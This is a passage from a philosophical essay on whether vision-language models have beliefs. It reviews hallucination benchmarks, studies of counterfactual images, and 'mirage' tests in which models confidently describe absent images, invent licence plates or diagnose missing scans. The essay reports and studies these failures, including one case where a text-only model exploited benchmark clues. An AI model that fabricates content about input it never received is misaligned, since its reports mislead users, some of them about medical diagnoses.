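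This reply shows that a model's beliefs could be about distant things, but it doesn't show which ones. In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière propose two conditions for an internal state to refer to something in the world. The state must carry information about that thing, perhaps through a long chain of causes, and evolution, learning or training must have selected the state because carrying that information was useful. If these conditions apply to image training, they favour the view that the model's states refer to mugs rather than vectors. People write captions about the things that photographs show, so training favours states that carry information about those things. But training doesn't clearly favour states about the mug on the desk over states about the mug as pictured, since a caption usually fits both.

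Davidson's idea of triangulation gives a reason to choose the picture as the stimulus. On this idea, two speakers fix what they are talking about by responding to a common cause. A user and a model discussing a photograph both respond to it, while the vectors affect only the model. The user may never have been in the room with the desk, and if the image was computer-generated, there was no desk. So the best general choice of stimulus is the picture, understood as showing a mug rather than as a grid of coloured dots. If we choose the picture, the model is right about the filtered mug and wrong about the lettering. The corresponding standard for a document is faithfulness to its text.

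### Network, conversation or character

A company can run one trained network in many conversations at once. One user might upload a photograph of a red mug while another, in a separate conversation, uploads a photograph of an empty desk. If the network itself held a belief about each photograph, nothing it did in either conversation would draw on both beliefs, which would be odd for a single believer.

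In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, Chalmers argues that people are talking to a virtual entity tied to the memory of a particular conversation, rather than to the abstract model or the hardware running it. On his view, whatever resembles a belief about the mug belongs to the conversation that contains the photograph. Goldstein and Levinstein instead treat questions about representation as mainly about the language model, and questions about dispositions to act as mainly about the chatbot built on it. But they consider the two together because the chatbot's words are samples from the model.

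Assigning beliefs to the conversation makes the correctness constraint harder to apply. "Mostly correct" describes a set of many reports, and a conversation may contain only one. If experimenters test a model on 1,000 photographs and start a new conversation for each, the overall score measures the network's accuracy, not that of any one conversation. The score can still be relevant to a single report, as a person's eyesight is relevant to one glance. But for Davidson, the content of a mistaken report depends on the speaker's past. A new conversation has no past of its own, so the network's training would have to supply one.

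The believer might also be a character. Suppose a user asks a chatbot to speak as a sea captain who can't see colours, and the chatbot describes the red mug as grey, which fits the role but is wrong about the picture. If the chatbot calls the mug red as soon as the user ends the game, it is natural to attribute the belief that the mug is grey only to the captain, as readers attribute beliefs to characters in novels. However, the helpful assistant that answers ordinary questions may also be a character produced by training, in which case ending the game only replaces one character with another. A character could also persist while several copies of the network took turns producing its lines.

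The conversation is the most convenient choice for descriptions of images because it contains the photograph, the report and any later answers that depend on the report. Experimenters who choose it still have to exclude role-play. Otherwise, if the model says "grey" while playing a captain, they will count the answer as a mistake about colour.

### Whether a reply is a sentence held true

Quine's linguist and Davidson's interpreter both need to know which sentences a speaker accepts. A chatbot produces a sentence because someone has asked for one, so it isn't obvious that it accepts the sentence. Cappelen and Dever discuss a case in which a user asked ChatGPT for the world record for crossing the English Channel on foot, and it gave a detailed answer about a man who crossed at low tide. They suggest that ChatGPT may have a powerful compulsion to do what users ask, and so gives a nonsensical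 answer when no correct one is available. Similarly, if someone uploads the photograph of the mug and asks what colour the dog is, the answer "brown" may reflect the pressure to answer more than any acceptance that there is a dog.

The software usually chooses among likely tokens with some randomness, so the same question can get inconsistent answers each time it is asked, as Hattiangadi and Schoubye point out. If a model sees the same photograph ten times and calls the mug "red" eight times and "orange" twice, an interpreter can't treat all ten replies as what a single speaker holds true. She could take the proportions as a sign of how confident the model is, or conclude that it has no settled view.

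Some philosophers deny that chatbots make assertions. Mallory's *Fictionalism about Chatbots* (2023) treats conversation with them as a kind of make-believe. *Chatbot apologies* (2025) applies a similar account to "quasi-assertion", with the prompts and outputs as props in the game. It also discusses Ori Freiman and Boaz Miller's idea of quasi-testimony, which is machine output that users experience as testimony and expect to be true. On these accounts, a user can still sensibly ask whether a description fits the photograph. If it does, the user learns something about the photograph, but the fit doesn't show that anyone accepted the description.

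The connection between asserting and believing is clearest in sentences such as "There is a mug on the desk, but I don't believe there is." The sentence could be true, yet it sounds absurd, which philosophers call Moore's paradox. *Assertion and Belief* (2026) studies this paradox in language models by putting the model in the position of a listener. Some of its prompts present a statement by an imagined woman called Robin and ask the model to rate, from 0 to 10, how likely she is to have been in each of several situations when she made it. Others ask whether what Robin says makes sense. A model that answered well would grasp how other people's assertions relate to their beliefs, but its own replies might still not be assertions, just as someone can know the rules of chess without playing.

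Cappelen and Dever tie belief closely to speech. In what they call a toy model, a chatbot believes something because it is inclined to say it, and it is inclined to say it because of its training. They compare this inclination to perception and suggest that it may be a way of "seeing" what the world is like. Taken literally, the proposal would mean that the chatbot also believes the sea captain's "grey". The proposal is more plausible if it covers only stable inclinations. A reply is a better candidate for a sentence the model holds true if the model still gives it when the user rewords the question, relies on it in later answers and withdraws it when the picture changes. A single "yes" to "Is there a mug?" is weak evidence of belief, because the model might have said yes to any question.

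### From good answers to belief

Cappelen and Dever's main argument starts from the observation that ChatGPT understands and answers questions. If a system reliably answers many different questions about a subject correctly, they argue, it has knowledge of that subject, and it believes whatever it knows. They conclude that ChatGPT has beliefs. They mention Davidson's view that belief is by nature mostly true as one possible explanation for such connections, but they rely only on the weaker claim that good answers are strong evidence of knowledge and that knowledge is strong evidence of belief.

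Sceptics object that calling the output an answer already assumes a mind. Cappelen and Dever spend much of their book defending that description as a starting point, and they note that people attribute minds to one another without first studying brains or choosing a theory of belief. But there are few other plausible explanations for what people say, while a chatbot's output could also be explained by the system having learned what answers look like.

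Their argument could be extended to photographs. A model that reliably describes what pictures show would then know what they show, and would therefore believe it. Much depends on what "reliably" means. A model that mentions a laptop because desks usually have one may be right about a photograph without knowing anything about it. Accurate descriptions would support the argument only if some were of pictures in which the usual guess was wrong.

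Cappelen and Dever also consider whether errors show that a chatbot has no beliefs. They think it is fair to compare chatbots to eight-year-olds, who contradict themselves and make things up, though nobody doubts that they have beliefs. The objection most relevant to image descriptions is that errors in easy cases are stronger evidence against belief than errors in hard ones. Someone who adds 3,477 and 2,508 and gets 5,975 has made a slip, while someone who says that 1 and 1 make 3 may not be able to add. A model that is wrong about whether a clearly visible mug is on a desk has made an error more like the second.

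They reply that cases that are easy for people may not be easy for a model. A person looking into a hollow mask sees an ordinary face that bulges outwards, because human vision developed among objects that mostly bulge outwards. The illusion doesn't show that the person can't see. A model's normal conditions would come from its training, so a photograph of a six-fingered hand might mislead a model as a hollow mask misleads a person. This reply is reasonable, but it could excuse any mistake if the interpreter decides which conditions were normal only after seeing the results, so she should decide beforehand.

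Lederman and Mahowald ask whether belief gives the best overall explanation of a system's behaviour, judged by accuracy, power (the range of circumstances covered) and tractability (ease of prediction). ELIZA, an early chatbot, fails this test because its behaviour, including its mistakes, can be predicted better by treating it as a table of stock replies. For a modern model, an explanation based on weights and training data would be accurate but far too complicated to use. But suppose a user says that Lu is a professor of French history, and the model then says that Lu teaches students, holds office hours and reads French. Anyone can predict these answers by supposing that the model believes what the user said.

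Lederman and Mahowald's criteria also allow for hallucinations such as Lu's job at Harvard. People have invented memories too, and their other behaviour still makes sense in terms of belief. Lederman and Mahowald consider both how common the inconsistencies are and how deep they go, but give no percentage at which belief disappears.

Lederman and Mahowald require the interpreter's predictions to be accurate, which is different from requiring the model's reports to be correct. A model that invented a dog in a photograph, then consistently placed it under the desk and warned that its tail might hit a nearby mug, would be wrong but predictable. On their criteria, it could have a false belief about a dog. Correctness still matters indirectly, because if a model usually describes photographs accurately, an interpreter who can see the photograph can predict what the model will say before it says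 anything. If its descriptions have little to do with the pictures, she has to wait for each description before she can predict the rest. The belief hypothesis then covers fewer circumstances and has less power. Lederman and Mahowald don't draw this conclusion about photographs, but it gives interpretationists a reason to expect mostly correct reports even when the meanings of the words are already known.

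### Representation, action and quasi-belief

Goldstein and Levinstein take the opposite approach to Cappelen and Dever and begin with existing theories of the mind. They collect five conditions that philosophers have set for mental representation. An internal state must carry information about the world, help cause behaviour, take part in recognisable patterns of reasoning, have a structure that mirrors what it represents, and result from some process of selection. They argue that language models meet all five. For the condition on structure, for example, they cite studies of how models represent colours and directions.

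Goldstein and Levinstein are less sure about action, because a chatbot acts mostly by producing words, and those may be too unstable to express goals. They find models' behaviour in games suggestive but not decisive.

By Goldstein and Levinstein's standards, an accurate image description would give more evidence about what a model represents than about how it would act. To describe many unfamiliar photographs correctly, a model probably needs internal states that carry information about what the photographs show and that affect its words. Images also weaken the objection that models know the world only through text, although Goldstein and Levinstein think that objection fails anyway. But a description is one isolated act, so it gives little evidence about whether the model would protect the mug, recommend moving it or give the same account to a user who asked differently.

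Chalmers proposes a way to discuss such evidence without deciding whether models really have beliefs. He says that a system quasi-believes something if an appropriate interpretation of its behaviour treats it as believing it. Interpretationists define belief itself this way, but Chalmers is only defining a new term. Someone who thinks that belief requires consciousness can therefore agree that a model quasi-believes there is a mug in the photograph. Chalmers answers the objection that models are too unstable to interpret by saying that a "core of consistency is enough", even if a model is too inconsistent on some subjects to have quasi-beliefs about them. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), he separately proposes looking for such attitudes inside the model, which requires a different kind of evidence.

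Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, objects that the term covers too much. ELIZA could be said to quasi-desire to know more about the person typing, yet the difference between ELIZA and a language model doesn't feel like one of degree. He also thinks philosophers will eventually have to determine whether a model has beliefs or only quasi-beliefs. The first objection can be answered if, as Lederman and Mahowald require, an interpretation is appropriate only when it does better than simpler explanations. ELIZA's stock replies explain its questions well enough. On the second, Congdon is right that the term doesn't settle whether a model has beliefs, though Chalmers designed it to leave that question open.

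A model's accurate description of an image is good evidence of a quasi-belief if the model's other answers agree with the description. Chalmers's definition doesn't mention correctness, so a consistent but false description could also express a quasi-belief. Whether a model could have mostly false quasi-beliefs about its images depends on what makes an interpretation appropriate. If an appropriate interpretation must follow the principle of charity, the correctness constraint applies to quasi-beliefs too.

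### Checking words against the world

In *Talking About Large Language Models* (2024), Murray Shanahan sets a higher standard for belief. A bare language model computes which words are likely to come next, and he thinks it is misleading to say that such a system believes what it writes. He holds that a system believes something in the full sense only if it can check it against reality outside the conversation and change its mind accordingly. Cappelen and Dever reply to such requirements that many people are dogmatic and still have beliefs. They add that a chatbot can update, and give an example. They told ChatGPT that a bag held 999 large red marbles and one small blue one, and it was 99.9 per cent confident that a marble drawn at random was red. When they added that the marble was small, its confidence fell to zero. But this doesn't meet Shanahan's requirement, because ChatGPT had only their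 description of the bag and nothing outside the conversation to check it against.

Shanahan considers whether images could supply what language models lack for belief, but he is not persuaded by vision-language models that have only learned which words go with which images. Such a model may describe a picture as showing a dog because the picture contains a kennel, which usually appears with dogs. A system would have a better claim to belief, he thinks, if it formed hypotheses about an image, checked them against the image and learned from the results. On his view, a correct description is little evidence of belief until there is also evidence about which part of the picture produced it.

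In *What Are Large Language Models Doing?* (2024), Keith Frankish also takes a restrictive view, although he is sympathetic to Dennett's way of attributing beliefs. He regards a chatbot as playing a "chat game", in which the aim is to make suitable conversational moves. Any beliefs it has would then be about the game. When a user asks what is on the desk, "A red mug next to a laptop" is a good move if the photograph shows those things, so a system that aims only to reply well could still be accurate often. Evidence against this reading would have to come from cases where the most suitable-sounding reply does not match the picture.

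## Experiments with the image present: how often descriptions are right

Vision-language models usually describe a photograph correctly when its contents are typical. When it shows a familiar thing with one unusual feature, such as a dog with five legs, they often get that feature wrong, usually by reporting what is normal. Whether their reports are mostly correct therefore depends on which pictures the experimenters choose and which statements they count.

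### Turning a description into a score

An examiner can rarely mark a whole description right or wrong, because even a short one makes several claims. "A red cup stands beside an open laptop" is right only if there is a cup, it is red, there is a laptop, it is open, and the two are next to each other.

An early measure, CHAIR, counted only objects. *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning* (2018) introduced it as a comparison between the objects in a caption and those that people had labelled or mentioned in the same photograph. It has two versions:

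CHAIRᵢ = hallucinated objects / all objects mentioned

CHAIRₛ = sentences with a hallucinated object / all sentences

Suppose the caption is "A red cup and a book stand beside a laptop" and there is no book. One of the three objects is hallucinated, so CHAIRᵢ is 1/3, and CHAIRₛ is 1 because the only sentence contains an error. If the cup is actually blue, both scores stay the same, because CHAIR checks only whether the objects are present.

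*Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models* (2023) criticised this kind of scoring for favouring short captions and for depending on the wording of the instruction. It proposed a replacement, POPE, in which the model answers yes-or-no questions such as "Is there a chair in the image?" Half the questions are about objects in the picture and half about absent ones, so a model that always says yes scores 50 per cent. The absent objects can be chosen at random, from objects common in photographs generally, or, as *Nullu* (2024) explains, from objects that often appear with those in the picture. The last kind is the best check on guessing, because a model that relies on which objects usually appear together will say there is a chair at a desk even when there isn't one.

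Researchers still use both measures, but cautious models can score misleadingly well on them. *Mitigating Entangled Steering in Large Vision-Language Models for Hallucination Reduction* (2026) used POPE to compare methods for reducing hallucination. Most methods made the models' yes answers more reliable but also made the models miss more of the objects that were there. For this reason, *ClaimDiff-RL* (2026) counts false claims and missing facts separately, using 160 images with captions written by people.

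Many newer tests have a second language model split a description into its smallest factual claims and check each one. Under the prompt in *BalCapRL* (2026), a claim counts only if it is true and a person could point to the thing in the image. This allows claims such as "there is a cup" but excludes ones such as "the room feels welcoming". The scoring method makes a large difference. *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* (2026) gave one long caption by Alibaba's small Qwen3.5-4B model about 0.30 when matching its words against reference captions, and 0.85 when another model judged its claims. Qwen3.5-4B ranked worst of the models under word matching and best under the other method. Word matching lowered the caption's score because much of its wording was neither right nor wrong about the picture.

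Counting questions and spatial questions, such as whether the cup is to the left of the laptop, are easier to mark. A wrong count can also show whether the model gave the expected number. But some tests force an answer. The instructions in *UNICBench* (2026), a counting test, require models to reply with only a number, never refuse, and always give their best estimate. A wrong number under those instructions is weak evidence that the model accepts it.

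### Eighteen right and two wrong

The measured accuracy of a description can depend heavily on which claims the examiner counts. Suppose a photograph shows an ordinary desk with two odd features: a mug with three handles and a clock with only one hand. A model writes a description containing 20 claims. Eighteen are about common features, such as the laptop being open, and all are right. The other two, that the mug has one handle and that the clock has two hands, are wrong.

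| What the examiner counts | Right | Score |
|---|---|---|
| All claims | 18 of 20 | 90% |
| All claims, after the model adds ten safe ones such as "the laptop has a keyboard" | 28 of 30 | 93% |
| Only the eight claims that name an object | 8 of 8 | 100% |
| Only the claims about unusual features | 0 of 2 | 0% |

Each of these scores is valid, and the 90 per cent is a reasonable one to use for someone who wants captions for searching a photo library. But a person who knew only that the picture showed a desk would probably have got the same two claims wrong and the others right. The 90 per cent is therefore what we would expect from a model that recognised a desk and filled in the rest.

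Grading errors by severity, as *Beyond Seeing* (2026) does, would change the total, but it wouldn't help much here unless the graders considered handles important. An examiner can also make a score look worse by requiring a model to reject more false statements about each image. *Once Correct, Still Wrong* (2026) uses a measure that requires a model to reject all of them, and notes that the measured hallucination rate rises with the number of statements. If a model rejects each false statement 90 per cent of the time, independently, it will reject all of a set of five only 59 per cent of the time.

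### Pictures that contradict expectation

Researchers test whether a model's answer follows an unusual feature by making pairs of pictures that differ only in that feature. For *Vision Language Models are Biased*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025) made pictures of 23 kinds of bird with three legs and 68 kinds of mammal with five. They also added a stripe to the three-stripe Adidas logo, changed national flags and removed pieces from chessboards. They checked the pictures by hand, discarded unclear ones and asked neutral questions such as "How many legs does this animal have?"

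They tested Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, all from 2025. All five answered every question about the unaltered pictures correctly. On the altered ones, they averaged 17 per cent correct across seven kinds of picture, and 2 per cent on animal legs. About three-quarters of their answers would have been right for the usual version. GPT-5, then newly released, averaged 31 per cent, with 85 per cent on chess pieces and 5 per cent on legs. *Beyond Perception Errors* (April 2026) reported that several open models were still close to zero on the three-legged animals.

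The models also did badly when they didn't have to give a number. When Vo and colleagues showed them the normal and altered animals side by side and asked whether both had the same number of legs, they correctly said no only 12 per cent of the time, well below the 50 per cent expected from guessing. Over five runs of the whole test, o4-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave their most common answer to a question 93 per cent of the time on average. If a model nearly always repeats a wrong answer, an interpreter can't dismiss that answer as random.

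Newer models do better on a different set of pictures, but their errors are of the same kind. *CounterCount* (Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues, 2026) uses 554 pairs of normal and altered pictures, with alterations such as a giraffe with five heads and a car with six wheels. The numbers are mostly small, to limit errors caused by difficulty with counting, and there are no yes-or-no questions, because models tend to answer yes. The study tested 16 models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna, released in June and July 2026. With four answers to choose from, the models averaged 91.6 per cent correct on the normal pictures and 49.5 per cent on the altered ones. In 77 per cent of the errors on altered pictures, the model gave the usual number.

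Claude Sonnet 5 had the highest score on normal pictures, 96.9 per cent, but scored 47.5 per cent on altered ones. The best result on altered pictures was 64.6 per cent, from Google's open 31-billion-parameter Gemma 4. These scores may understate what the models can do, because Alzahrani and colleagues turned off extended reasoning for the main test. When they turned it on for four open models, accuracy on altered pictures rose by an average of 3.8 percentage points. They did not try this with the two commercial models.

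The difference between 17 and 49.5 per cent doesn't measure progress from 2025 to 2026, since a giraffe with five heads is much easier to notice than a dog with five legs. Models also gave the usual number more often when the editors had removed something (about two-thirds of the time) than when they had added something (22 to 36 per cent).

*Seeing What Is Actually There*, published in July 2026, tested models on more than counting. It used original and edited pictures in five areas, and the models did well on the originals. For the edited pictures, the table gives the share of answers that were right and the share of errors that matched what is usual.

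| Edited pictures | GPT-5: right | GPT-5: usual answer | Claude Sonnet 4: right | Claude Sonnet 4: usual answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether an object is there | 57.7% | 36.5% | 62.3% | 36.2% |
| Counting | 15.1% | 84.5% | 19.5% | 73.7% |
| Fashion | 44.3% | 54.5% | 42.6% | 56.0% |
| Industry | 85.1% | 14.5% | 67.3% | 32.3% |
| Medical | 31.5% | 66.3% | 41.5% | 56.8% |

GPT-5 was right about most of the edited industrial pictures but missed most of the counting questions, so a single percentage can't describe how well it reports unexpected details.

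All these tests depend on the pictures showing what the examiners think they show. *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* (2026) reports that only 36 per cent of the altered pictures generated for counting questions were usable. The figure was 38.5 per cent for spatial questions, where the edit changes only how two objects are arranged, and about 90 per cent for colours and shapes. Image generators also seem to tend to produce the usual version. Vo and colleagues asked one for an Audi with five rings on its badge and often got the normal four. Without careful checking, an examiner could mark a model wrong for correctly describing a picture that the generator had failed to alter.

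### How people do on the same pictures

For each picture in *CounterCount*, Alzahrani and colleagues took the majority answer of 25 people, which was right for 98.9 per cent of the normal pictures and 97.5 per cent of the altered ones. Comparing the models with these scores is a little unfair to the models, because majority answers hide individual slips and everyone had passed a trial that included altered pictures, so they knew what to expect. But when the researchers warned the models that some images were altered and told them to count only what they saw, average accuracy on the altered pictures rose only to 53.8 per cent, so lack of warning explains little of the difference.

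Vo and colleagues measured individual people, and limited how long they could look. Their 78 participants counted the legs of normal and altered animals.

| Viewing time | Right on normal animals | Right on altered animals | Usual number given for altered animals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 seconds | 93% | 50% | 34% |
| 0.5 seconds | 99% | 70% | 18% |
| 1 second | 98% | 83% | 14% |
| 2 seconds | 100% | 94% | 5% |

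People who see a picture for only a fifth of a second often make the same mistake as the models, recognising a dog and assuming it has four legs. A longer look corrects most of these errors. Attempts to correct the models had mixed results. Asking the five main models to double-check raised their average across all the tasks by only 2.7 points, whereas removing the background from the pictures raised it from 17 to 38 per cent. GPT-4.1 improved from 10 to 61 per cent on altered animals when Vo and colleagues showed it two labelled examples, one normal and one altered, and told it that the next animal had an unusual number of legs. With the same help, o4-mini improved only from 0.2 to 8 per cent. Longer reasoning raised some models' accuracy to about 40 per cent on part of the test, but reasoning beyond that point lowered it. When o4-mini could crop and enlarge the pictures, it did so for only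 30 per cent of the questions. It got about half of those right, compared with a quarter overall, though it may have chosen to enlarge the easier pictures.

Some models trained to point at objects did much better. Molmo-72B counted the legs correctly on 90 per cent of the altered animals when it marked the legs before answering, and on 49 per cent overall. So the pictures contain enough detail for a model to count the legs. In at least one small model that failed the task, probes could detect the extra leg in the activations.

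### Which reports should be mostly correct

The figures of 91.6 and 49.5 per cent depend on the choice of pictures, so neither is the share of a model's reports that are correct in general. The obvious guess is right for normal pictures, and experimenters design altered pictures to make it wrong. To apply the correctness constraint, we need a reason to choose one class of reports over another.

Quine's linguist tests a sentence by changing what the speaker sees and asking again. She learns very little from "The laptop has a keyboard", because the verdict is the same for almost every picture of a laptop. She learns more from "The mug is red", "There is a chair" and "The cup is to the left of the laptop", because ordinary pictures differ in these respects. The constraint should apply to claims like these, which can be checked against the picture but would often be wrong if guessed from the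 rest of the scene. A correct answer should count fully only if the model also answers correctly when the relevant feature is different. In the invented desk example, this would remove most of the 18 correct claims from the score and keep the two wrong ones.

Scoring by pairs changes the published results. In *CounterCount*, a model that always gave the usual number would be right about every normal picture and no altered one, so it would score 50 per cent overall but get no pair right. The 16 models averaged 49.5 per cent on altered pictures and were wrong about 8.4 per cent of normal ones. On average, they therefore got both pictures right in between 41.1 and 49.5 per cent of pairs, depending on how many of the errors on normal pictures were in pairs whose altered picture the model got right. Some of those correct answers were lucky guesses among the four options.

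The strangest pictures, such as those of five-legged dogs, may be as unfair to a model as the hollow mask is to a person. That objection is weaker for features that vary in ordinary life, and *CounterCount* includes some of those. On altered houses, such as a cottage with three chimneys, the models gave the right number 82 per cent of the time and the usual number 9 per cent of the time. On altered insects and other crawling creatures, the figures were 20 and 73 per cent. Training gives a much firmer expectation about insects because nearly all of them have six legs, while houses differ in how many chimneys they have. Larger numbers probably made the insects harder too, since accuracy fell from 69 per cent when the right answer was two to 20 per cent when it was seven or more. But trouble with counting alone would have produced a wider spread of wrong numbers.

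These results suggest applying the constraint to each subject separately. People given two seconds meet it for both chimneys and legs, but a model could meet it only for chimneys. An interpreter would then have better grounds for crediting the model with beliefs about the chimneys in a picture than about the legs.

The false reports about legs still depend partly on the picture. When Alzahrani and colleagues replaced "parrot" with "animal" in their questions, the results hardly changed, so the models must have been getting the expected number by recognising the subject in the image. If a model says that a five-legged puma has four legs, its answer is good evidence that it recognised the puma, but gives an interpreter no reason to think that it counted the legs.

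## Experiments with the image removed: descriptions of pictures never supplied

Removing the picture tests whether a model's answer depends on it at all. Vision-language models often describe a picture anyway, and on some widely used tests of visual understanding they answer roughly a third to a half of the questions correctly without the pictures.

### Questions about a missing picture

In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) wrote 200 questions, each about an accompanying image, and sent them to models with no image attached. The set, called Phantom-0, has ten questions in each of 20 categories, including X-rays, birds, satellite views, circuit diagrams and handwritten notes. A typical question is "What is the license plate number shown?" The models included versions of GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5. The researchers queried them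 through the companies' developer interfaces and gave no further instructions, except to add "Answer based on the image" where a question could be read as a general one.

GPT-5 then judged whether each answer mentioned a missing image or expressed any uncertainty. Every other answer counted as a mirage:

mirage rate = 100% − share of answers that mention a missing image or express uncertainty

The models' rates averaged more than 60 per cent across the categories. When the researchers added a common instruction to base all statements on the visual evidence, most models' rates rose to between 90 and 100 per cent.

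The answers were often specific. Gemini 3 Pro gave a Texas number plate, BYR 3342, and counted 98 people in a crowd. Asked what tissue a microscope slide showed, GPT-5 named kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 named heart muscle, and each listed the structures that supposedly identified it. Asadi and colleagues call this a mirage, in which the model invents the input itself and then reasons from it, and distinguish it from an ordinary hallucination, in which the model adds a false detail to a real input.

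To find out what models tend to invent, the researchers asked Gemini 3 Pro to describe and diagnose five kinds of medical image: a skin mole, a heart trace, a brain scan, a chest X-ray and a pathology slide. In each request, they told the model that there was one attachment, but they never supplied an image. They ran each request 200 times with different random seeds. "Normal" and replies without a diagnosis were among the most common answers, but diseases taken together were more common than either. These included urgent conditions such as melanoma and a severe type of heart attack.

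The request may explain some of this lean towards disease, because people who ask for a "final diagnosis" of a mole usually have a reason to worry about it. The answers also varied too much for an interpreter to treat any single diagnosis as the model's settled view.

### What the question takes for granted

Every Phantom-0 question presupposes an image. "What type of fracture is visible in this chest X-ray?" implies that there is an X-ray and that it shows a fracture. A person would see at once that there was no X-ray. A model receives a single sequence of vectors, and if the upload fails, the sequence is shorter, but the user's words still imply that an image is there. The model may be going along with the user, as ChatGPT may have done when someone asked it for the record for crossing the English Channel on foot.

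Some of the study's results support this explanation. Models noticed missing images more often in the companies' ordinary chat applications than through the developer interfaces. When Asadi and colleagues added the false statement "Number of attachments: 1", mirages became about as frequent in the chat applications as through the developer interfaces. The mirage rate therefore partly measures how readily a model accepts a false assumption. But a user who asks for a number plate implies only that there is one, and the model made up BYR 3342 itself.

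The scoring is also crude. The judge checked only whether a response expressed doubt or mentioned a missing image, so a confident answer from general knowledge would count as a mirage even if it described no picture, while a long invented description with one hesitant phrase would not.

Giving the model the wrong picture is a fairer test, because the user is then right that there is an image. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) used blank images and real images of the right kind that weren't the ones the questions were about. Its judge compared each answer with a caption of the image the model had received, and the researchers checked the judge against 420 human labels. Mirage rates for ten base models ranged from 45 to 88 per cent. *Detect Before You Leap* (Miah, Haque and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models on about 19,000 samples and found rates of 57 to 75 per cent when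 the models had no relevant visual evidence. A false assumption that an image is attached therefore can't explain all mirages.

Training can greatly reduce mirages. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* reports that mirage rates fell to between 3 and 18 per cent after models were trained to decline questions about blank or mismatched images. Mirages about blank images disappeared, and most of the remaining ones involved wrong pictures from the right field. As a side effect, the models sometimes declined to answer questions about valid pictures. According to the paper, ordinary training never corrects a model's responses to blank or mismatched images. A high mirage rate may therefore mean that a model never learned to say that a picture is missing, not that it can't detect this.

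### Missing-image tests by the laboratories

OpenAI measured this behaviour before anyone called it a mirage. Its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes a test based on CharXiv, a set of questions about charts in scientific papers, with all the images removed. An automatic classifier labelled 87 per cent of responses from the older model o3 as deceptive, compared with 9 per cent from the reasoning version of GPT-5. OpenAI's launch announcement described the same results as confident answers about images that did not exist. During training, OpenAI had removed important content, such as images, from some users' requests and rewarded GPT-5 for admitting it could not do the task. The test closely resembled this training, so the 9 per cent rate may not apply to other kinds of missing input.

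The improvement did not last. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (December 2025), which covers GPT-5.2, reports results for two versions of the test.

| Model | Attempted an answer under strict output requirements | Attempted an answer under lenient output requirements |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 Thinking | 34.3% | 34.1% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 88.8% | 54% |

A model can't follow a prompt that requires it to output only an integer and also mention that the chart is missing. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 prioritized the output format in such cases. This explains only part of the increase in answers about missing images, because GPT-5.2 still answered more often than GPT-5.1 when the format requirements were lenient. Over the same period, OpenAI's estimate of deceptive responses in ordinary use fell from 7.7 to 1.6 per cent, so a model's tendency to answer questions about missing images does not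 simply follow its general honesty.

GPT-5's 9 per cent on CharXiv is also very different from the rates on Phantom-0. The two tests used different questions and scoring, and Asadi and colleagues included versions of the models with little or no reasoning. An interpreter therefore can't assume that a model has the same mirage rate for every kind of question and setting.

Results for later models are harder to compare. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) estimates deception from conversations that represent ordinary use, in which missing images are presumably rare. It reports that GPT-5.4 was worse than GPT-5.2 at asking for missing context in conversations about health. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of the system card for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, reports that on 500 prompts with absent attachments or unfilled placeholders, the model avoided inventing the missing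 material 93.8 per cent of the time, compared with 80.8 per cent for the best earlier Claude model. These prompts cover more than images, but the results suggest that inventing missing material was becoming less common in at least one family of models.

### Right answers without the picture

A mirage can also be correct. Asadi and colleagues gave GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 the questions from six standard benchmarks, once with the images or videos and once without. For each model and benchmark they calculated

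mirage score = accuracy without images / accuracy with images × 100%

MicroVQA, for example, has 1,042 questions about microscope images. GPT-5.1 answered 43.8 per cent of them (456) correctly without the images and 61.5 per cent with them. Its mirage score is the first percentage divided by the second, or 71 per cent. The four models' mirage scores averaged between 70 and 80 per cent across the benchmarks.

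GPT-5.1's score of 71 per cent overstates how well it could do without the images, because some of its correct answers were luck. The MicroVQA questions have five options, so random guessing would be right 20 per cent of the time. Subtracting 20 points from its accuracy with and without the images lowers the ratio to 23.8 / 41.5, or 57 per cent. Guessing has a larger effect on VQA-RAD, a set of yes-or-no questions about medical scans. A model that was right 80 per cent of the time with the scans, and guessed at random without them, would get a mirage score of 50 / 80, or 62.5 per cent.

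Asadi and colleagues also state that, for every model and benchmark, accuracy without images was greater than the gain from adding them. Their own counts seem to contradict this for Gemini 3 Pro, though the counts may come from a separate run. On MicroVQA, the model was right 32.2 per cent of the time without images and 68.8 per cent with them, a gain of 36.6 points. On MedXpertQA-MM, a set of expert-level medical questions, its accuracy was 37.9 per cent without images and rose by 39.9 points with them. Even so, the 32.2 per cent on MicroVQA is well above the 20 per cent expected from guessing, so the model must have got some information from somewhere other than the images.

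That information could come from the wording of the questions, from knowledge of which diseases are common, or from test questions that leaked into the training data. Gemini 3 Pro did better on MicroVQA and MedXpertQA-MM when the prompt named the benchmark, which suggests it had learned something about these particular tests. Mohammad Asadi said in an interview for Tangermann's *Frontier AI Models Are Doing Something Absolutely Bizarre* that people underestimate how much information a question can contain that they miss but a model trained on the whole internet can detect.

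To see how far such clues could take a model, the researchers trained Qwen2.5-3B, a text-only model with about three billion parameters, on 100,000 questions and answers from ReXVQA, a chest X-ray benchmark. On a held-out test set, it beat all the frontier models in the comparison and beat radiologists by more than 10 per cent on average. It also wrote explanations that described X-rays it had not been given, some of them indistinguishable from the benchmark's own explanations.

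This result is stronger evidence about the benchmark than about radiology, because the text-only model had been trained on 100,000 of the benchmark's questions and the radiologists had not. It is also the clearest counterexample to the idea that correct reports are enough for belief. The model answered questions about the X-rays correctly more often than the radiologists did, but it could not take images as input, so any beliefs it had could not have come from looking at a patient's X-ray.

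### Telling the model to guess

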